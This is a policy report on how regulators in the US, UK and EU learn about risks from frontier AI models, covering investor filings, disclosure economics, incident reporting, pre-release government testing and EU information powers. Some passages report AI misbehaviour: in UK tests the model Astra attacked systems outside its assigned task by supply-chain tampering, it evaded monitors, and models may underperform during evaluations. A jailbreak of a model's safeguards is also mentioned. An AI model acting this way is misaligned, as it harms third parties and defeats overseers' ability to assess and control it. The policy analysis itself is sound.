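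Lawyers also tend to make the text general. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies initial public offerings, says that long lists of risks are common in such filings. Mowshowitz is more critical, and thinks Anthropic downplays the danger "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice to sound like a normal company. David Hsu of the Wharton School takes the warnings more seriously, and told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. Mowshowitz is probably right about the tone, but a regulator can quote even a vague admission when asking for details.

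So far, the SEC's AI cases have mostly been about companies that made their technology sound better than it was. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand. Nate was a private company, so private developers can also face charges for lying to their investors.

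Hiding a danger from investors can be fraud too, but investors and regulators may disagree about what counts as bad news. A model that finds unknown flaws in well-defended software may look like an excellent product to an investor, even though it is a serious risk to the public.

### Which developers file

| Developer | Position at the start of December 2026 | Who reports to investors |
|---|---|---|
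| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Private | No public filings required |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | Alphabet |
| Meta | Listed | Meta |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June | SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | Private, based in China | No public filings required in the US |

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing, the largest on record. That day its chief executive, Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Courts often treat broad promises like this as too vague to sue over, so an official should give more weight to what the S-1 says about slowing down than to the promise.

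A parent company's reports are less useful because what is material depends on the whole group. Google DeepMind could discover something that would transform a smaller company's prospects but hardly affect Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising. Alphabet's investors might hear nothing about it.

OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It therefore did not have to make a public filing with the SEC in August about Astra's hacking ability. A listed company could probably have withheld that information too, at least until its next quarterly report.

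## What gives a developer reason to report, delay or stay silent?

OpenAI told the public about Astra's hacking ability in August, before any law clearly required it to. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied why companies volunteer awkward facts about themselves, and their models also help explain when companies keep quiet.

### Why silence can look bad

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number, but doesn't have to give it. A buyer who sees an unlabelled box should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said so. The buyer should likewise read "at least six" as exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he might as well give the true number.

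Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with what he called a persuasion game, which he suggested could describe a regulated firm facing a regulator. Suppose that developers' hidden risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with 100 the most dangerous, and that a regulator restricts each developer according to the risk it expects. If nobody reports, the regulator assumes 50 for everyone, so developers below 50 gain by reporting. The regulator then assumes 75 for those still silent, whose risks run from 50 to 100, so developers below 75 report too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer at 100 has nothing to gain by reporting.

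This result would leave little need for reporting laws if it held for AI, but it requires a regulator that can check reports, knows the developer has something to report, and acts on its suspicions. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can effectively verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which an official reading a system card can't do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned before SB 53, recommended a "trust but verify" approach and proposed legal protection for outside evaluators as one way to support it. A state can hardly restrict a company merely for saying nothing, and it can't notice a company's silence about a model it has never heard of.

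Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to review only some of the evidence. The seller then reports the most favourable items. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests, each equally likely to give any risk score from 0 to 100, and an official reads only the five results that the developer lists first. The developer would list the five lowest scores, which will average about 14, although all 20 average about 50. A sceptical official would assume that the other 15 scores were no better than the worst of the five, but only if the official knew that those 15 tests had been run.

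### What happens when reporting is costly

Reporting can reveal secrets to competitors or delay a release. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of reporting to the theory. Here *k* is that cost, measured on the same scale as risk, and *T* is the risk at which a developer is indifferent between reporting and staying silent.

1. Silent developers have risks from *T* to 100, so the regulator assumes their average, (*T* + 100)/2.
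2. A developer with risk *T* that reports bears its true risk plus the cost, *T* + *k*.
3. Setting these equal gives *T* + *k* = (*T* + 100)/2, so *T* = 100 − 2*k*.

At *k* = 20, only developers with risks below 60 report, and the riskiest 40% stay silent. A developer with a risk of 70 would bear 90 if it reported but only 80 if it stayed silent, because the regulator assumes that silent developers have the average risk of their group. Each extra point of cost silences another 2% of developers, because those who stop reporting are less risky than those already silent and so lower the group's average risk. At a cost of 50, nobody reports.

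An expected penalty for silence, *s*, offsets the cost of reporting, *k*, so *T* = 100 − 2(*k* − *s*). With *k* at 20, an expected penalty of 10 points would halve the silent group to 20%. For everyone to report, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to match the full cost of reporting.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the general version of this model and gives evidence that such costs matter. Companies often redact contracts they must file with the SEC, and managers sometimes refuse to give amounts or dates on calls with investors. Richarson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) reports that Verrecchia later showed that companies disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it hurts them more. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often imprecise, so withholding the results hurts a developer less.

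The theory does not automatically support reporting laws. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that markets produce too much disclosure, because sellers spend money on it to distinguish themselves, and that governments should subsidise sales made without disclosure. He warned that this conclusion seemed to depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent anything. The conclusion is also a poor guide to policy on frontier AI, where a report may help officials prevent harm to people who never bought anything from the developer.

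### Why a developer might prefer not to test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers withhold information, even when releasing it wouldn't help a competitor, because outsiders may not know whether the managers have any. In the more general terms of *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, unravelling fails once the audience doubts what the speaker knows.

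Suppose that half of developers have tested their models, that reporting is free, and that a developer that hasn't tested can't prove it. The regulator can't tell untested developers, whose risk is 50 on average, from tested ones that are hiding bad results, so it assumes that every silent developer has the average risk of the whole silent group, which is about 59. Tested developers with risks above 59, or 41% of them, therefore stay silent. Even if only one developer in ten hasn't tested, about 24% of the others stay silent.

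A simple duty to report test results would stop developers with bad results from passing as untested, but it would also remove a reason to test. If every tested developer had to report, the regulator would know that a silent developer hadn't tested and would assume a result of 50. A developer that tested would also expect a result of 50 on average, so it would pay for the test and gain nothing. Under voluntary reporting, it could publish a good result and hide a bad one. In the example with half of developers tested, the regulator's estimate under voluntary reporting would average about 41 for a developer that tested and 59 for one that didn't.

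Lawmakers can avoid the problem by requiring tests as well as reports. They can also make developers disclose what they haven't tested. CDT, a US civil liberties nonprofit, argues that developers would be more reluctant to skip important tests before a release if they had to admit it publicly. The rules on quarterly summaries in California and New York require neither. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline also tempts developers not to investigate, because the 72 hours may never start if a company doesn't look into a strange log entry.

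Developers have their own reasons to test. They need to know whether a coding agent deletes customers' files, because customers will leave if it does. They are probably more tempted not to test whether a model could help someone make a virus, because few customers will pay more for a reassuring answer and an alarming one means expensive safeguards.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

A developer that can't prove its model is safe can sometimes give evidence of it by doing something that a less careful company would find too expensive. Spence's 1973 paper applied this idea to education. Employers can't see talent directly, but a degree is evidence of talent, even if workers learned nothing useful, as long as talented workers find it easier to get than others do.

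Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $50 million to a developer. Letting evaluators search its internal data would cost a careful company $10 million in staff time, but it would cost a careless one $100 million because the evaluators would find problems that delay its products. Only the careful company would invite them in. If companies can redact whatever they like, the careless one can also let evaluators in for about $10 million, so outsiders learn nothing from the invitation. Anthropic's invitation to METR falls somewhere between these two cases, because Anthropic redacted the report heavily but left in an uncomfortable conclusion.

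Grossman describes another option, a warranty. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, so a maker that refuses to cover breakdowns arouses suspicion. An AI developer that rates its risk as very low could similarly offer to pay for any harm. The offer would be convincing for moderate losses, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

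Without verification or a costly signal, a regulator has only the developer's word. Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied this situation, now called cheap talk, in which the speaker can lie without penalty. They found that the speaker's message can still carry some information if the two sides want similar things, but that it gets vaguer as their interests diverge.

In a standard version of their model, suppose risk runs from 0 to 100 and a developer always wants the regulator to treat it as 10 points less risky than it is. The regulator can't rely on exact numbers, because a developer at 60 would claim to be at 50. At most, the developer can credibly report whether its risk is "low" (below 70) or "high" (above 70). The regulator then assumes a risk of 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A developer at exactly 70 would like the regulator to assume 60, which is equally far from both, so it has no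 reason to prefer either report. If the developer wanted to look 25 points safer, the regulator would learn nothing even from these two reports.

Verbal risk ratings in system cards resemble cheap talk when readers can't check them. In the example, "low" covers 70% of the scale. CDT similarly criticizes summaries that call a model's risk low or medium. It wants developers to publish enough detail for independent experts to repeat the tests, which would let a regulator verify the ratings.

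### Three kinds of statement, three audiences

| | Legal reports | Voluntary publication | Investor statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Officials, and perhaps a court later | Customers, researchers, journalists and possible recruits | Investors and their lawyers |
| What the developer gains | Compliance | A reputation for openness, and control over how the news first appears | Access to capital, and a defence if a risk it disclosed comes true |
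| What can go wrong | A fine for a missing, late or false report | Bad publicity, helping competitors, or penalties for misleading claims | Lawsuits over false statements or omissions that cost investors money |
| Where the theory fits | Reporting costs, reduced by the expected penalty | Cheap talk, except where outsiders can check the tests | Verifiable disclosure for the accounts, mostly cheap talk for alignment |

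Developers get the least in return for reports required by law. To remedy this, Kolt and colleagues suggest that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it from others. Their proposal would share information about risks and safeguards with participating companies, but give details of training and commercial plans only to the government. Developers would benefit from their competitors' safety lessons, although the leading ones might expect to contribute more than they received.

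The same fact may please investors and alarm officials. Smith describes a 1990 economic model by Wagenhofer in which good news about a company makes another party more likely to harm the company. In some outcomes, the company discloses only moderate news and withholds both the very good and the very bad. By this logic, a developer would describe its AI model as capable enough to buy but not dangerous enough to restrict.

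OpenAI did the opposite when it announced that Astra might be at the Critical level, so these models can't fully explain what developers disclose. Smith cites Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), who found a similar problem with ordinary companies: voluntary disclosure models can't explain how often managers forecast bad news. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they wait. OpenAI may also have expected the news to leak, and it stood to gain from warning security teams and showing them that it had a powerful product.

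CDT expects developers' incentives for voluntary openness to weaken as models improve. A better model earns more, so each day of delay for testing or reporting costs the developer more revenue. It may also have more dangerous abilities, which the developer may be embarrassed to disclose. Regulators therefore have a reason not to assume that developers will stay as open as they are now.

Smith notes that a developer can benefit from delaying a report when other public news is on its way. During a two-week delay, it might fix the flaw and announce the problem and its solution together, or a rival might disclose something worse. Waiting is riskier if an employee, a victim or an outside tester could reveal the problem first.

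### Fines compared with revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, or roughly $62,500 a minute. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about 16 minutes of that revenue.

| Maximum fine | Equivalent at Anthropic's first-half revenue |
|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York: $1 million | 16 minutes |
| Later violation in New York: $3 million | 48 minutes |
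| Later violation under New York's original bill: $30 million | 8 hours |
| EU: 3% of worldwide annual turnover | 11 days, or about $977 million |

By the third quarter, Anthropic was earning $1 million in about eight minutes. The EU maximum remains at 11 days of revenue because it grows with turnover. The states' fixed amounts are a larger share of revenue for smaller companies. For a developer with annual revenue just above $500 million, the threshold for state fines, $1 million is more than 17 hours of revenue. The state fines apply per violation, so a company that broke several duties could owe more.

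These figures matter only in comparison with what a developer might lose by reporting. Suppose a report could lead to a two-week delay for a new model that would bring in a tenth of Anthropic's first-half revenue. The delay would postpone about $126 million of sales. If the company counted those sales as lost and weighed them only against a $1 million fine, silence would cost less than reporting whenever the report had more than a 0.8% chance of causing the delay, even if the state was certain to catch the company. Under the EU maximum, reporting would cost less if the chance of getting caught was above about 13%, even if the report was certain to cause the delay. These calculations overstate the incentive to stay silent, because many of those sales would come later and revenue isn't profit. But regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, which makes silence more attractive.

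### What the fines leave out

Lawsuits can cost far more than fines. Alphabet's $350 million settlement over the bug in Google+ was 350 times California's maximum fine. Fear of lawsuits can encourage a developer either to report an incident or to hide it. If a developer's agent damages a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers might use an honest incident report as evidence, since an exemption from public records requests doesn't necessarily keep a document out of a court case. But if the developer hid the incident and it came out later, a jury might punish the concealment as well as the damage.

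Concern for reputation can also encourage either disclosure or silence. A 1% fall in the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion would cost its shareholders $15 billion, far more than any of these fines. Admitting a problem may cause such a fall immediately, while hiding it may avoid the fall or lead to a larger one if the problem is discovered later. A company that expects to raise money every year has more to lose from a reputation for hiding things than one about to run out of cash.

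Governments are also customers. An agency can cancel a contract if it learns that a model is unreliable, and a developer hoping to win a contract may prefer not to mention its model's failures. Lying is riskier than silence, because under the False Claims Act a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. If the government paid $100 million for a model that proved worthless, the company could owe $300 million before penalties.

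Finally, a candid report may lead to restrictions. If officials restrict only the model in the report, the company's rivals might sell equally dangerous models that they have not tested as carefully, and officials can expect fewer candid reports. The company would lose less to its competitors if the restrictions applied to every developer.

### How aviation protects people who report

Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a programme for reporting near misses. Because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, NASA took over collecting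 the reports in 1976.

NASA removes names and other identifying details from aviation safety reports before it shares them. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The reporting system has collected more than two million reports, many of them about events that harmed nobody and that officials would otherwise never have heard of.

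The reports that pilots send to NASA have well-known weaknesses. Pilots choose what to report, so the number of reports on a problem doesn't show how common it is, and a rise may only mean that more people have noticed it. NASA generally doesn't verify the reports, and once it has removed the names, investigators can't easily ask the pilots follow-up questions. Some pilots also report mainly to protect themselves.

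The FAA has a separate programme for companies, which can avoid a fine by promptly disclosing a violation and fixing it. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks, and an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure even though the airline kept flying some of those aircraft. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine only in 2008, after two of its inspectors took their concerns to Congress. If companies can avoid fines by disclosing violations, someone has to check that the violations have been fixed.

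NASA's aviation reporting system would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Anonymity works for pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but an official could probably guess which of a few developers had sent a report. A waiver of state fines would also be worth less to a developer than the FAA's waiver is to a pilot. California and New York mainly fine developers for failing to report an incident rather than for the incident itself, so a company that reports on time already has little to fear from fines. It has more reason to fear lawsuits and new restrictions, which a waiver like the FAA's would not prevent.

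## Does government testing before release give a current picture?

Officials who can run a model themselves don't have to rely on the developer's claims about what it can do. In 2026, both the United States and the UK tested leading models before release. But these tests depended on companies handing over their models, and American officials reportedly prefer to receive models that are almost finished.

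### How a test works

Testers give the model tasks that would be dangerous in the real world, such as breaking into a simulated company network. CAISI, the federal testing institute, looks for hacking skills and help with building biological or nuclear weapons, according to CyberScoop. Its early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major models before and after release. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

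Government testers may find a new ability in an early version of a model months before release, but further training can change the model. A nearly finished version is closer to what customers will get, though by then the developer's staff may have been using it for a long time.

The developer can also switch off some safeguards for the test, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Testers then learn what the model could do for someone who got past the classifiers or stole the weights. Testing with the classifiers on shows how hard they are to get past. Officials need both results, because a model that is excellent at hacking may be reasonably safe to sell behind strong classifiers but would still be very dangerous if stolen.

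The developer and the testers see the results first, and the public may never see them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that CAISI's early agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out some frontier companies.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order giving federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. A White House official told Semafor that the agencies met the 1 August deadline. Officials briefed companies on 4 August. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official had already confirmed that the framework was final when *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*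 (Forlini, 2026) described it as a draft that day.

The White House has not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown on 13 October. Most of what outsiders know beyond the order itself comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the White House didn't let companies scan or photograph the final text, so some of these people may be working from memory.

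The table separates the text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) from the anonymous accounts, most of which come from Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August.

| Question | The order | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are excluded |
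| Who decides? | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials | Officials from several agencies take part in the review |
| How long does the government get? | Up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners" | No further detail |
| Which version does it get? | Not specified | One as close as possible to the public release |
| How is the model protected? | Confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk rules | High-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it |
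| Who gets it next? | Partners chosen by the developer and the government together | No clear answer on who qualifies |

Under the order, the government gets 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, not before its public release, as news reports often say. Partners may get the model before the public does. If they got it two weeks earlier, officials could have it 44 days before the public.

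The order also lets a developer ask whether a model "under development" is likely to be covered. Officials could hear about a model well before the 30 days begin, but only if the developer asks. If officials are encouraging companies to send nearly finished models, they are giving up some of this early notice.

The reported definition of a covered model is vague. One of Axios' sources summed it up as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. The largest developers probably do, but a smaller one might not. A source in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) said only a handful of companies were in the briefing room, though Forlini's sources said a variety of smaller companies attended.

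### How voluntary is it?

The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market.

Earlier in June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June the company received a government letter barring foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model without US permission. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

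The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government had heard about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that would give users abilities like Mythos's. The tip came from a partner that CNN identified as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. If this account is right, the government's most forceful action against a model that summer began with a tip from another company after release, not with a government test.

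The accounts differ on how long the suspension lasted, partly because they measure different things. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the department eased some restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The controls therefore lasted 18 days, and Fable was unavailable for about 19.

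OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a limited preview for selected partners. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation, while Ghaffary and Eastland write that the administration approved the partners, which would be much stronger control. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The wider launch came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

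The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. That slightly overstates the law, because the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, not the framework, and lawyers have questioned whether export controls apply to the use of a model at all. But it fairly describes developers' incentives, since a company that has watched a competitor lose its best models for 19 days would see a serious risk in refusing a request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which sounds much like licensing.

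The third case is Astra. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted it for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither OpenAI nor the government had to publish the result or say that a review had taken place.

The length of the review isn't public either. Astra's release began on 3 September, so a full 30-day review would have had to start by 4 August, the day the White House briefed companies on the framework. OpenAI concluded only on 6 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Unless officials already had access under an earlier arrangement, they probably had less than 30 days.

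Some members of Congress want to make these reviews compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill introduced on 10 November that would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The NSA would also receive information about training and safety tests, and would check whether the model could help with hacking or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

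### What has happened to CAISI

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI had no permanent head and had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). This report keeps the old name. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI.

The White House removed one CAISI director after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and the next resigned in July. The head of CAISI's parent institute now also runs CAISI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the findings, but others think the move could bring CAISI more influence and money.

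CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story in which unnamed sources said officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while agencies carried out the June order. The Associated Press found in November that publication had not resumed. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, June 2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones.

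Because of the pause, state regulators in Sacramento or Albany can no longer learn anything from CAISI's public reports. CAISI may still be testing, and the federal government may know as much as before.

### What the UK found

AISI still publishes test results. In April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, AISI reported that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No model had finished the attack before. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result didn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company.

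AISI also tested Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported the results on 28 September. In 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task by tampering with software that other people would install (a supply-chain attack). Nobody had asked it to do this, and the whole environment was simulated. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

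AISI's finding about Astra concerns the model's behaviour as well as its abilities. It suggests that Astra could attack somebody else while doing a legitimate security task for an honest user, at least with the classifiers off. An official who knew only that Astra was a very good hacker might have concluded that it was safe in the hands of honest users.

The public learned this 25 days after Astra's release began, and even longer after the tests. AISI presumably knew much sooner, and may well have told OpenAI and British ministers. One government can therefore get a fairly current picture from a test whose results reach regulators elsewhere weeks later.

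### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company could see a model during training and watch how staff use it, without waiting for the company to submit it for testing. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

METR's study at Anthropic probably comes closest so far to having permanent embedded evaluators, but it began a month before Amodei's promise and ended in October. A permanent evaluator would have noticed a model that appeared in November. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's S-1 suggests that embedded evaluators were still only planned when the company filed it in late October.

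The firmest dates are for company commitments, not government testing. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House that included internal controls and an independent external auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

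An auditor's role may be narrower than an embedded evaluator's. Suppose a company's controls require a human to approve every agent that connects to the internet. An auditor could confirm from the records that someone approved each one. An embedded evaluator could also ask whether the approver understood what the agent could do. The published milestones don't require the auditor to test models or send findings to a regulator.

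### Europe's plans for its own tests

The EU's AI Office needs software and expertise to use its power to evaluate models. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help. The work included tests for weapons risks, hacking and loss of control, and a software environment in which officials could test agents.

A ready-made environment would save time, because officials would not have to build the simulated networks and tools for each agent test after they got access to a model. They could also run the same test on models from several companies, which would make the results easier to compare than those in the companies' own system cards.

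But it wouldn't give the AI Office a model any earlier. The EU's powers mainly concern models on the European market, so the office may test a model only after release unless the developer cooperates sooner. Conner raises the question of whether the American framework limits sharing with foreign governments. If it does, European and British testers could find it harder to get early access to American models.

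### What a test can miss

The American process selects models by their hacking ability. A model that is only average at hacking but very good at guiding a novice through making a virus might never count as a covered model. CAISI can test for biological risks under its separate agreements, but those are voluntary too.

Some models never reach the testers. Besides open models, these include any that a company keeps for its own use, because the 30 days are tied to a planned release. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might decline to take part. Semafor, citing Politico, reports that the review would also exempt cheaper models and cover only the best ones from American companies. A cheap model next year may be as capable as this year's best, so officials would need to keep updating the threshold.

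Even for a covered model, access 30 days before release may come late. In the earlier example, a model finishes training on 5 January and is released on 1 June. If it went to partners and the public on the same day, the government's access would start on 2 May at the earliest, 117 days after training ended. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would almost double in that time.

A month is also short for finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model attacks an outside system in one of every 1,000 runs. Testers who made 500 independent runs would have about a 61% chance of never seeing an attack (0.999^500). If customers ran the model a million times a day, it would make about 1,000 attacks. Testers can improve their odds by looking for situations that provoke the behaviour, but they have to think of the right situations first.

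Models may also behave differently during tests, as Astra did when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. Breaking into a simulated bank shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may be incapable, badly set up or holding back.

Finally, the findings may not reach anyone who can enforce a rule. The NSA can classify a result, and neither CAISI nor AISI can order a developer to do anything. The Commerce Department can impose export controls, as it did on Fable 5, but that is a blunt response to a fault that may need only a better classifier. Officials in California and New York can seek fines for misleading safety claims, but they are not guaranteed access to the federal test results that might show a claim is false.

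### Should the process be secret?

The best argument for keeping the reviews secret is that the government learns about models' hacking abilities before its adversaries do. Semafor's technology columnist argues that the reviews are really meant to give the United States a head start in attack and defence, which officials would want to keep private. He also doubts that anyone can yet certify a model as safe, so publishing a list of tests might give people false confidence. Detailed results could also help criminals choose a model and get around its safeguards, and developers might train their models to pass tests they had seen.

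These are good reasons to keep test methods and unfixed flaws secret, but not the whole framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, not the framework itself. An official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a compromise modeled on export controls. For decades, the government has published limits on such things as encryption key length and processor speed while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review. A developer could then predict, before training ended, whether its model would be subject to review.

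De Mooy also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government cited a specific legal power to stop it. During the GPT-5.6 preview, nobody outside the talks knew when the review period had started, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended. She writes that roughly 100 organisations had access by August, without any published rules on who was eligible.

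Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure facilities, so they could check the work without making it public. The extra step would take time, which matters when the whole review may last only 30 days.

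Publishing basic facts about each review would be much less of a burden. De Mooy proposes that the government release yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and give prompt notice of any restriction. Yearly figures would be too old to warn anyone about a particular model. A short notice that a review had finished, without the results, would be more useful to a state regulator, who could then ask the developer what the testers found.

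## What can regulators learn by demanding it, or from insiders and the press?

A state official who asks a developer what government testers found may get no answer. The EU's AI Office can require one. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and congressional committees can too, within limits. Officials also learn from employees and newspapers about things they never asked about.

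### How the EU asks for information

The AI Office usually starts with technical discussions with developers, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

If talking isn't enough, the Commission can send a formal request under *Article 91* of the Act (European Commission edition). It can ask for the technical documentation developers must keep, or for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false answer. Because developers of the largest models must assess and reduce systemic risks, most questions about a dangerous ability would be relevant to compliance.

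*Article 101*, also in the European Commission's edition, sets the same maximum fine for ignoring a request, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, as for failing to report an incident. For a large company, the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, so a developer whose revenue has since tripled risks at most 1% of its current revenue. The Commission can impose the fine only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company that truthfully reports what its logs contain has probably complied, even if careful logging missed some of what happened.

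Under EU competition law, the Commission can request information from a company in two ways. The company may ignore a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. It must answer a request made by formal decision. A law-firm article on Mondaq describes a similar division in the AI Act for certain complete AI systems. The Act's Article 91, which covers models, has no such division and requires the developer to answer.

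The AI Office nevertheless called its first letters simple requests. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't reply, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine. So the Commission seems to be using Article 91 in two stages, although Article 101 would let it seek a fine after the first refusal.

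### How the EU can test a model

If the answers to its written questions are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission edition), after consulting a board of member states. It can skip the questions if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and ask for everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the testers do, which would make it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train a model to pass them.

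The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation, but it has to consider any contracts they had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, though it could make the most experienced evaluators harder to appoint. METR, for example, tested an OpenAI model in June under a non-disclosure agreement.

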